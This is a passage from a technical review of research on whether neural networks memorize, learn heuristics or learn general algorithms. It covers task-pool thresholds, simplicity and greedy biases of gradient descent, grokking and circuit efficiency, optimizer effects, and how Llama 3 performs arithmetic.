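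With $p=113$, the training half has 6,328 answers of about 6.85 bits each, or about 43,000 bits in total. These networks stored only 0.785 bits per parameter in a test with random answers, so memorizing the training answers would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that got almost every answer right on both halves were slightly smaller than that, so here limited storage did lead to a rule that worked on unseen cases.

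Somewhat larger networks had room to store all the answers, but they still learned to solve the unseen divisions at the same time as the training ones. Only even larger networks memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking.

Song and Ye explain this as a race. They timed how long networks took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information, and found that the number of passes through the data was roughly

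$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.07\,e^{11.11 f},$$

where $f$ is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. If they fill a tenth of it, memorizing takes about 37 passes. If they fill half, it takes about 3,100. So memorization becomes very slow long before it becomes impossible, and a network that can learn the rule in fewer passes will learn the rule. The point at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset. These were tiny networks doing one kind of sum, but the result means that comparing capacity with the amount of data can't by itself predict whether a network will memorize.

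### Memorizing a pool of tasks or inferring each new one

A language model often has to infer from the prompt which of many tasks it faces. Several groups have studied this by training small transformers on tasks from a finite pool. In one version, from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), each task is an urn of coloured balls. The network is given a series of balls drawn from one urn and has to predict the next.

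Suppose the pool has only two urns, one 90 percent red and the other 10 percent red, with the rest of the balls blue. The first three balls drawn are red, red and blue. A network that has memorized the pool can work out that the mostly red urn is nine times as likely as the other, and predict red with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. A network that hasn't can start by assuming that every proportion of red is equally likely and count the balls it has seen, which gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60 percent.

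Memorizing gives better predictions for urns in the pool. But for a new urn that is half red, its predictions keep swinging between nearly 90 and nearly 10 percent as chance favours one colour or the other, while counting soon settles near 50. (Memorizing the pool is not the same as memorizing training items, since the sequence of balls is new each time. The network stores the tasks and still has to infer which one it is facing.)

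Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran an influential early experiment of this kind. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input $x$ of eight numbers and an output $y = w\cdot x$ plus some random noise, and had to predict the output for each new input. The best strategy for a known pool of $M$ tasks is to average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

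$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best strategy for tasks that could be anything is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that uses no stored tasks:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

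where $X$ and $y$ collect the example inputs and outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the network's accuracy closely matched the memorizing strategy's, and it did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples from each task eventually pushed the network away from ridge regression when the pool was below this threshold, but brought it closer when the pool was above it. A network trained above the threshold could solve new tasks about as well as any method can, even though memorizing the pool would have given it a lower training loss.

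A lack of raw storage probably doesn't explain this. A network of that design has roughly 1.6 million parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could hold about 20 bits for every number in a pool of 32,768 tasks, although the network would also need room for using those numbers. Raventós and colleagues checked whether the network was memorizing the tasks imprecisely by comparing it with a memorizing strategy that blurs each stored task. The network did better on new tasks than this strategy did, even when the strategy used the best possible amount of blurring.

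Adding layers to a smaller network, or widening its layers, raised the threshold, so the network kept memorizing with larger pools. Weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training, lowered the threshold. Both effects are evidence against the idea that limited capacity favours memorization.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complicated it is. After $N$ steps of training on a pool of $D$ tasks, they put the odds in favour of memorizing at $e^{\eta}$, where

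$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

$\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorizing beats generalizing in average loss on the training tasks. The last term is the extra complexity of memorizing, defined as $\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})$. To estimate $K_M$ and $K_G$, the researchers wrote a program for each strategy, compressed it together with any data it needed, and counted the bits. They chose the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to fit the networks' behaviour. The formula gives an even mix of the two strategies' predictions when $\eta$ is zero, and almost pure memorization when $\eta$ is large and positive.

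Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler, generalizing strategy wins. As $N$ grows, the better fit of memorizing counts for more, and the network may switch. A larger pool delays the switch in two ways. The memorizing program has more tasks to list, and its advantage in loss shrinks, because a large enough pool of urns contains something close to every possible urn. The switch comes when the two terms of the formula are equal, so its time $N^{*}$ satisfies

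$$(N^{*})^{1-\alpha}=\Delta K^{\beta}/(\gamma\,\Delta L).$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the right-hand side would make the switch take four times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, regression and a classification task, in 72 sets of 11 training runs. It fit well, explaining about 97 percent of the variation in the regression networks' predictions. But its measure of complexity, compressed size, is only a rough guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the estimated size of the generalizing program by five to get a good fit.

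Networks with wider feed-forward layers (the parts that process each position separately) had a smaller fitted penalty on complexity and memorized more. This agrees with the effect of size in the smaller regression networks and in modular division.

The group also corrected Raventós and colleagues, who had concluded that beyond their threshold, more training only moves a network towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had mainly measured the distance between the network's predictions and those of ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance to the memorizing strategy. With pools of 256 and 512 tasks, the network generalized throughout training and kept getting closer to ridge regression, but it approached the memorizing strategy faster. They conclude that it would probably have switched to memorizing eventually, perhaps after a very long time. This is an extrapolation,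 but the evidence shows that getting closer to ridge regression does not rule out a later switch.

### Two thresholds, one for speed and one for capacity

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that a race and a capacity limit both operate, at different pool sizes. Their tasks were Markov chains, processes that move among ten states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A two-layer transformer saw part of a sequence and had to predict the next state. It could generalize by looking up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or it could recognize which chain from the pool had produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities. The second method predicts equally well from a shorter sequence.

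With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized and never learned the general method. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to learning speed. The circuit for the general method took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorization took longer with more of them. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output, and the other then receives weaker corrections. When the group trained 64 networks on 94 chains, with different random starting values, each network either formed the general circuit early or never formed it.

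Two interventions support this account. Slowing only the learning of the general circuit, without changing the network's design, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving a later layer the chain's identity raised the threshold about tenfold.

Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the networks generalized first and later switched to memorizing. The group estimates that above about 7,000 chains, the networks would generalize indefinitely because they can't reliably store and retrieve so many. The 7,000 figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from how the delay before memorization grows with the size of the pool. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that networks memorized gives about 5,000.

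The limit also appears to depend on more than the number of bits. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognized chain into predictions cut the limit by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that recognizes the chain made almost no difference. So the networks ran short of circuitry for using what they had stored, which a count of bits per parameter doesn't measure.

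A shortage of layers may even favour memorization. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* cites experiments on artificial sequences in which models needed one attention layer to memorize but two or three to generalize. The heuristics reply is therefore stronger when based on limited depth than on limited storage.

### Which abilities depend on narrowly used weights

Full-sized language models don't have a known pool of tasks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for parts that a trained model uses more for memorized text than for other text. The researchers, at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, used OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters.

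Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction. Reciting a particular passage may depend strongly on a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so the loss averaged over a large sample of text is nearly flat along each of them. The average loss stays curved along directions that matter for many kinds of text. The group split the weight matrices into components and estimated each one's average curvature as $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ reflects how strongly ordinary text activates the component's input and $\lambda_i$ reflects how much the loss depends on its output. They then deleted the flattest components from three of the model's 32 layers, keeping enough to account for 60 percent of the total curvature in each edited matrix.

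Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9 percent of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards, it could complete 3.4 percent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
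| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It mostly retained facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on rarer relations, such as the head of a company, fell by as much as 78 percent. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its average log loss by about 0.18 natural-logarithm units per token.

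The results for the mechanism claim are mixed. Recitation, rare facts and arithmetic depend on narrowly used parts of the model, as a sceptic would expect, but logical reasoning and reading from a source mostly do not. The experiment also can't show what the narrow parts contain. Merullo and colleagues point out that a rarely used direction might belong to a precise and sophisticated procedure, so the drop in arithmetic does not prove that the model had memorized sums or used crude rules.

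### From artificial pools to web text

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 suggest that the main pattern does not depend on the details of one experiment. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives it for a simplified network. With few tasks, the loss on new data rises as training continues, and with many it falls steadily. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents generated from a finite set of hidden topics, which is a little closer to text. With enough topics, a network first learns to infer the mix of words from the current document, and only later relies on the particular topics in its training data. The first, more general stage lasts longer when there are more topics.

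The numerical thresholds almost certainly don't carry over to web text. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them. Every task is also equally common in the regression and Markov-chain experiments, while some tasks on the web are far more common than others. One language model could therefore memorize a famous speech, which is a single item repeated many times, and also learn a general method for calculating slopes, where the numbers keep changing. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. Across these experiments, general methods were more likely with more varied data, and memorization was more likely with more spare capacity. Developers train language models on extremely varied text with very little spare capacity.

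The artificial tasks are least informative about heuristics, because each has a compact general solution that a small network can learn in full. The network mainly either learns that solution or memorizes the training pool. Gibson and colleagues saw something like a heuristic early in training, when their networks predicted each state from its overall frequency in the sequence and ignored the current state. That rule works poorly but applies to any chain, and the networks dropped it once they had learned something better. But much of what people write about may have no general solution that a network can reach, and a network without room to memorize might then accumulate more rules of thumb.

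## Which solutions gradient descent finds first

A network that cannot store its training text can still lower its loss by learning rules of thumb or general methods. The heuristics reply is that gradient descent makes the large, easy gains first. Whether this favours heuristics depends on what makes a solution easy to reach, and researchers have two main accounts of that. On the simplicity account, training favours simple functions. This should favour general algorithms, since one compact rule is simpler than a long list of special cases. On the greedy account, training assembles small parts that each lower the loss separately, which should favour heuristics.

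### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

If a network had 30 on-off switches instead of continuous parameters, a function that depends on only 10 of them would leave the other 20 free, so about a million settings (2 to the power of 20) would produce it. A function that depends on 20 switches would leave only 10 free, so 1,024 settings would produce it, and random settings would produce the simpler function 1,024 times as often. The same reasoning applies to real networks, where a function that fixes fewer parameters takes up a larger share of the possible settings.

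Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this effect. They gave a small network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Every function took seven bits as input and returned one bit, so it amounted to a string of 128 answers, and about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions exist. The group estimated the complexity $K(f)$ of a function by compressing its string of answers. The probability $P(f)$ that random parameters produced it stayed below a limit that fell exponentially with complexity:

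$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants.

The bias has to be this strong because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. With ten extra bits of complexity, there are about a thousand times as many functions. If each is also a thousandth as likely, the two effects cancel, and the network has a fair chance of learning a simple function. The group trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and picking one at random would do no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, the trained networks did far better than that.

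Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but the network generalized much worse on simple targets. On very complex targets, the network did badly with either range. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse with the wider range.

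This is good evidence about why networks with more parameters than data generalize at all, but weaker evidence about the order in which training finds solutions, because the calculation treats gradient descent as if it drew random networks until one fitted the data. That approximation worked well for these small classifiers. However, Mingard and colleagues expect gradient descent to have further biases, and they think those biases probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

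Quintin Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed one such bias, a preference for general circuits. Suppose a network has to learn the answers to two questions. It could form a separate circuit for each, or one circuit that handles both. Each training example strengthens the circuits that help to answer it, while updates for other examples gradually weaken them. Both questions strengthen the shared circuit, so the network should end up using it, even though separate circuits form more easily. The same reasoning applied to Huang and colleagues' formula, which adds up a feature's utilities across the tasks it serves. By "general", Pope means only that a circuit gets many training examples right, so the shared circuit counts as general even though it has just memorized two answers.

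Pope had not tested the idea. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that most networks probably do combine shallow circuits into more general ones, and that this would explain why their loss falls smoothly. More recently, *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, by Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, proposed a similar mechanism for language models, in which updates that many examples share lead to solutions that generalize.

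### Picking the low-hanging fruit

The post *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues for the greedy account. Its central example, put in terms of switches, compares two solutions. The first consists of two circuits of 10 switches each, and each circuit lowers the loss by itself. The second is a single circuit of 20 switches that lowers the loss only when all of them are right. Both solutions require 20 correct switch settings, so they fill equal shares of parameter space. But guessing all 20 at once takes about a million tries, while guessing 10 and then the other 10 takes about 2,000.

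The greedy learner may even find the more complex solution first. An indivisible circuit of 15 switches fills 32 times as much of parameter space as the two-part solution, so the simplicity account predicts the single circuit. But guessing all 15 switches at once takes about 33,000 tries, so a learner that keeps every improvement will usually find the two smaller circuits first.

The switch example is only an illustration, because gradient descent doesn't guess. It computes the slope of the loss for every parameter at once, and a partly correct circuit may already lower the loss. If each correct switch helped a little, a learner could set all 20 one at a time in about 40 tries. The post acknowledges that how hard a circuit is to learn depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as on its number of parameters. The example is most realistic for a circuit that doesn't lower the loss until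 it is nearly complete.

Parity over a hidden set of bits comes close to that. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks to output whether the number of ones among half of the input bits was odd or even, without specifying which half. With 20 bits, there are 184,756 possible halves. A network that has identified nine of the ten relevant bits still can't predict the answer better than chance, so training gives it almost no signal that it is close. Theorists have proved that a broad class of learning methods needs exponentially many steps in the worst cases. The networks that He and colleagues trained had an easier task because they output the parity of all the bits so far, and after one bit the answer is just that bit.

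*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* tested a prediction of the greedy account, that a network with two ways to solve a task will learn both. Its experiment combined each image of a handwritten digit with a pattern that carried the same label, so either part was enough to classify the image. The network learned a separate module for each part, at similar rates.

A calculation in the post shows why a second method is worth learning. Suppose each method assigns probability 1 to the right label for 90 percent of images and equal probability to ten labels for the rest. The loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, on each image where a method fails, so one method alone has an average loss of 0.23. If the two methods fail independently, both fail on only 1 percent of images, and the average loss of the combination is 0.023. Adding the second method removes nine-tenths of the remaining loss, so gradient descent should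 favor learning it.

When the authors watched a network learn modular addition, its circuits often appeared in pairs or triples. This fits the greedy account less well, because a purely greedy search should find circuits one by one. The authors also state that the bias "does not imply a limit on the capabilities of current models". Later circuits can use the results of earlier ones, so a series of easy steps can produce a long and sophisticated computation. The greedy account thus gives some support to the mechanism claim, but its proponents do not draw the ceiling claim from it.

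### Two meanings of "simple"

Much of the disagreement between the accounts comes from different meanings of "simple". A function can be simple because a short program computes it, or because it is smooth, depends on few inputs at a time, or is quick to learn. Paren lists half a dozen definitions from the literature and suspects that they mostly agree, except on specially constructed functions.

Parity over hidden bits is such an exception. It can be written as a one-line program but is extremely hard to learn by gradient descent. The opposite case is a model that looks up each word of a text in a table of 50,000 scores and adds them up. The table is long, but moving any one score in the right direction lowers the loss immediately.

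Shortcuts often resemble the word table. Suppose a network learns to detect a disease from scans made at 500 hospitals. Each hospital leaves its own mark on its images and has its own share of sick patients, so the network can lower its loss by learning one number for each mark. This list of numbers is simple in that it is quick to learn, but it is too long to be a simple program. It also isn't general in Pope's sense, because each number applies only to one hospital's scans, and none of them helps with scans from a hospital outside the training set.

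A shortcut can also be general in Pope's sense and still fail. If every training image of a seven has a bright pixel in the same place, a circuit that detects the pixel gets every seven right until someone removes the pixel. A preference for circuits that serve many training examples doesn't prevent this failure, but training data in which the shortcut sometimes gives the wrong answer does help.

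### Grokking, step by step

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network learns when it groks, meaning that it generalizes only after memorizing its training data. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

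The network had learned to add by rotation. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ be the angle that stands for one unit. The computation then has three steps:

1. The network turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which give a point on a circle, and does the same with $b$.
2. It combines the two points into one at the angle $w_k(a+b)$, using the standard trigonometric identities for adding angles. The cosine of the new angle, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
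3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is correct.

Wrapping round at 113 needs no extra step, because 113 units make a whole number of turns.

A single value of $k$ would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. With $k=1$, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

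This method behaves as a general algorithm should. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The network uses the same five rotations for every pair of numbers, including the 70 percent it never saw in training.

The group tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the general circuit grew gradually. The network first memorized the training pairs, then built up the rotations, and finally lost the memorized answers. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed poor until this last phase, when it jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized solution had been adding noise that masked the general one. A sudden gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the mechanism behind it appeared suddenly.

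Shah suggested in the comments on *Hypothesis* that grokking is slow because a network that has memorized its data has almost no loss left to reduce. If so, taking much larger steps once grokking starts should speed it up. Pope and another commenter, Tom Lieberum, tried this. It worked in some runs and wrecked others, and Shah gave up the prediction.

The next year, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offered a more exact explanation. It depends on weight decay, which enters the loss as a penalty:

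$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the size of the parameters, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it gives the right answer a high score with small parameters. Once two circuits fit the training data, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

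Whether memorization or a general circuit keeps the parameters smaller depends on the amount of training data. Suppose, for illustration, that each memorized answer adds 1 to the squared size of the parameters, while a general circuit adds 900 however many answers it covers. Memorizing 500 training examples would then add less than the general circuit, but memorizing 5,000 would add more. The two are equal at 900 examples, and changing the strength of the penalty on squared size doesn't move that point because it scales both amounts equally.

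Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict two effects that nobody had reported, and found both. A network that had grokked went back to memorizing when they continued training it on a small enough part of the data. Near the crossover point, a network improved late in training but stopped partway, in one case at 83 percent accuracy on unseen items. These predictions are strong evidence for the account, at least in small networks with weight decay.

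An efficient solution can still have many parts, however. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) kept training networks long after they had grokked addition modulo 53. With weight decay on, they went from using a few rotations to nearly all 26 possible ones, although a single rotation is enough in principle. Weight decay favours this redundant solution over the shortest one because it penalises the squared size of the weights. One rotation of strength 5 has a squared size of 25, while five rotations of strength 1 give the same total strength with a squared size of 5.

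To replace memorization in this way, a network needs a compact general solution it can reach, enough training data to make memorizing inefficient, and some pressure that continues after it fits the data. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without such pressure, though they cite a paper that argues grokking can arise without an explicit penalty. The modulus also matters, since Schiffman's networks failed to grok within 50,000 steps when it was 11, 13 or 17. He attributes this to the smaller number of rotations available.

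Ordinary language model training differs in several of these respects. The model sees most passages only a few times and never fits them all, and much of the text has no compact rule behind it. Networks can also shift from generalizing to memorizing, as the ones trained on a pool of tasks did. Grokking still shows that gradient descent can find a general algorithm even when memorization already works, which rules out the strongest versions of the heuristics objection.

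### What language models learn first

Language models seem to learn patterns that involve few tokens first. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Rende and colleagues in which transformers learned low-degree interactions before high-degree ones. An interaction's degree is roughly the number of tokens it jointly depends on. A word's overall frequency depends on no other token, so models should learn word frequencies first and long dependencies late. Gibson and colleagues' networks followed this order on artificial sequences.

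Early learning of this kind fits the greedy account, because learning word frequencies reduces the loss a lot and doesn't depend on having learned anything else. But it doesn't show that the finished model is shallow, just as a child who learns to count first can still learn to multiply later.

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which networks learn discrete skills in order of use, turns the idea into a prediction about training time. It assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, which goes as $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$ for the $n$th skill. After $T$ steps, the network has therefore learned about $T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills, and since the removable loss goes as $n^{-\alpha}$,

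$$\text{removable loss}\propto T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the removable loss takes four times as many skills but eight times as many steps.

Michaud and colleagues checked the model on artificial data, then grouped the predictions of real language models into skills, based on which parameters training on each prediction would change. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies followed a power law consistent with how loss falls as language models grow. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time, possibly because skills share parts, so a rare skill takes less time to learn than its frequency suggests.

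The smooth curves alone are weak evidence for discrete skills, because other assumptions also produce them. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives power laws from barriers of varying height that a network must cross during training. The quantization model also doesn't specify whether a skill is a rule about one word or a procedure for long division, so even if the model were entirely correct, it would not establish the mechanism claim.

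### A skull in two halves

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in different contexts, such as counting bricks with one circuit and apples with another. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another.

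Their main evidence is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each image is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The group used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but new random parameters, to reproduce the skull. Its picture looks identical to the original.

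The networks are very different inside. The evolved network represents left-right symmetry in its early layers and uses the same features for both halves of the face. Changing one of its parameters might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a parameter distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning is responsible. The ancestors of the evolved skull were symmetric long before they looked like faces, so later features could build on the symmetry. Gradient descent fitted the final picture directly and learned the two halves separately. The group suggests that language models may likewise learn the same arithmetic several times, because their training mixes calculus with simple sums.

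The skull also counts against Pope's hypothesis, at least in this setting. A circuit shared by both halves of the face would help draw about twice as many pixels as one that draws a single half, but training did not find the shared circuit.

The experiment has serious limits as a guide to language models, and Kumar and colleagues call their paper a position paper. The network had only one picture to learn and saw every pixel of it in training, so there were no unseen inputs on which the fracture could cause errors. Kumar and colleagues allow that a network trained on trillions of skulls might discover that skulls are symmetric, though they think it might just as well become more fractured. They cite an earlier experiment in which evolution towards a fixed target also produced bloated networks, so the problem may come more from the fixed target than from gradient descent. In Sakana AI's *The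 AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents, instead of people, chose which images to breed, and a skull that they evolved was less fractured than one trained directly.

The paper's evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have had one method for counting everything, or separate methods that covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues expect fractures to do most harm where training data is sparse, as at the edge of human knowledge. The superhuman-prediction argument depends on models doing well there, but the paper does not measure their performance in that area.

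### How much depends on the optimizer and the architecture

Both accounts mostly describe plain gradient descent, but developers of large models use other optimizers, which turn the same gradients into different updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4. Muon evens out each update, so strong and weak patterns in the data change the network at the same rate.

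In a simplified network, plain gradient descent learns patterns one after another, strongest first. A pattern of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$, so one that is four times as strong takes a quarter of the time. A simplified version of the optimizer Muon learns all the patterns at once and finishes the weak ones first, with each taking time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$.

The difference can affect generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained with plain gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as in steps of 2, but the network trained with Muon could not. In another task, with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, plain gradient descent and the simplified Muon both fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly,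 but only plain gradient descent found the rule that covered all 49.

Muon sometimes did better than plain gradient descent. The group also added a telltale pixel to images of digits, as in the example of the sevens. When the pixel was faint, Muon relied on it more than plain gradient descent did. When the pixel was bright, it was a stronger pattern than the digit's shape, and Muon did better because it learned both at the same time.

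Gangavarapu and colleagues found that weakening the preference for simple features can improve performance. They studied an optimizer that favors solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. A simplified transformer trained with it learned easy and hard features at more similar speeds and reached a lower test loss. They then imitated the effect in real language models by repeating or varying the training examples that a model learns late. This improved accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 18 percent in relative terms. Learning strong patterns first still helps when those patterns are the shared structure, but it hurts when it leads the network to neglect important features that are harder to learn.

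The architecture also affects which solutions a network learns. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed curves that a transformer applies to its internal values with curves fitted to a particular task. The modified networks learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast and generalized better on some other tasks. Curves fitted to one algorithmic task lost most of their benefit on others, and the gains on ordinary language were small. So standard transformers suit language fairly well but exact algorithms rather badly, which may partly explain any heuristics they use for arithmetic.

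Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks, on hidden parities with some wrong labels. The transformers handled the wrong labels better, but the perceptrons made better use of extra data on complex features. The transformers had trouble learning these features from large amounts of data, even when the features were perfectly reliable. This supports the worry that a transformer may miss a difficult regularity that would improve its predictions. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

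### Whether separate training runs reach the same solution

If gradient descent strongly favours certain solutions, networks that start from different random parameters should learn similar mechanisms. Schiffman looked for the smallest part of a network's activity that is necessary and sufficient for a task, which he calls its algorithmic core. He trained three transformers on the same four-state Markov chain. Their parameters had almost nothing in common, and their cores lay in almost unrelated directions. Yet each core had three dimensions, and after a change of coordinates the cores carried nearly the same information, with correlations of about 0.99.

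Networks trained on modular addition agree less closely. All of Schiffman's networks learned to rotate, but they used different frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different circuits when they changed the training settings, and that simple networks used far more frequencies than transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. Many kinds of training therefore seem able to produce rotation, though its details depend on the run.

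Schiffman also examined six language models from four families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each one, a single direction in the network's activity controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural, and reversing it made the models swap "is" and "are". That is impressive agreement among models with different designs and training data, but it concerns a choice between two options, made after the model has found the subject. Models could share the direction that stores the result and still find the subject differently, some with a general grasp of grammar and others with a collection of rules about which nouns tend to come before which verbs.

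## How language models do arithmetic

Grammar is an awkward test case for the heuristics reply because nobody can write down the full rule for finding the subject of an English sentence. In arithmetic, everyone knows the general algorithm and answers are easy to check, so researchers have studied in great detail how language models do simple sums. Their accounts seem to contradict one another. One group found a large collection of narrow rules, another found a trigonometric algorithm, and a third found two estimates made in parallel.

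### Tracing a subtraction through Llama 3

Nikankin and colleagues studied the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four are base models with no extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were bare problems such as "226−68=", with numbers from 0 to 300. They kept only problems whose answer is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass. Llama 3 8B got 97 percent of additions right, 96 percent of subtractions, 92 percent of whole-number divisions and 84 percent of multiplications. Pythia got only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right.

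To find which components do the calculation, the group ran the model on 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with its output on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. If the probability of 158 falls, or the probability of 38 rises, that component matters. They repeated this for every attention head and feed-forward layer, at every position in the prompt.

In the resulting circuit, three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position, where feed-forward layers compute the answer. A simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activity only at that position, and only from about halfway through the layers. To test the circuit, the group replaced the output of each component outside it with that component's average output. The model kept 96 percent of its performance, measured by how highly it scored the right answer.

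Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (1.5 percent) were necessary, or 3,200 neurons for each operation. The group plotted when each one was active across all pairs of numbers, and compared the plots with several kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer to an addition is between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | Both numbers leave 2 when divided by 5 |
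| Digit pattern | The answer to an addition has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical numbers | A subtraction takes a number from itself |
| Several answers | The answer to a division is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

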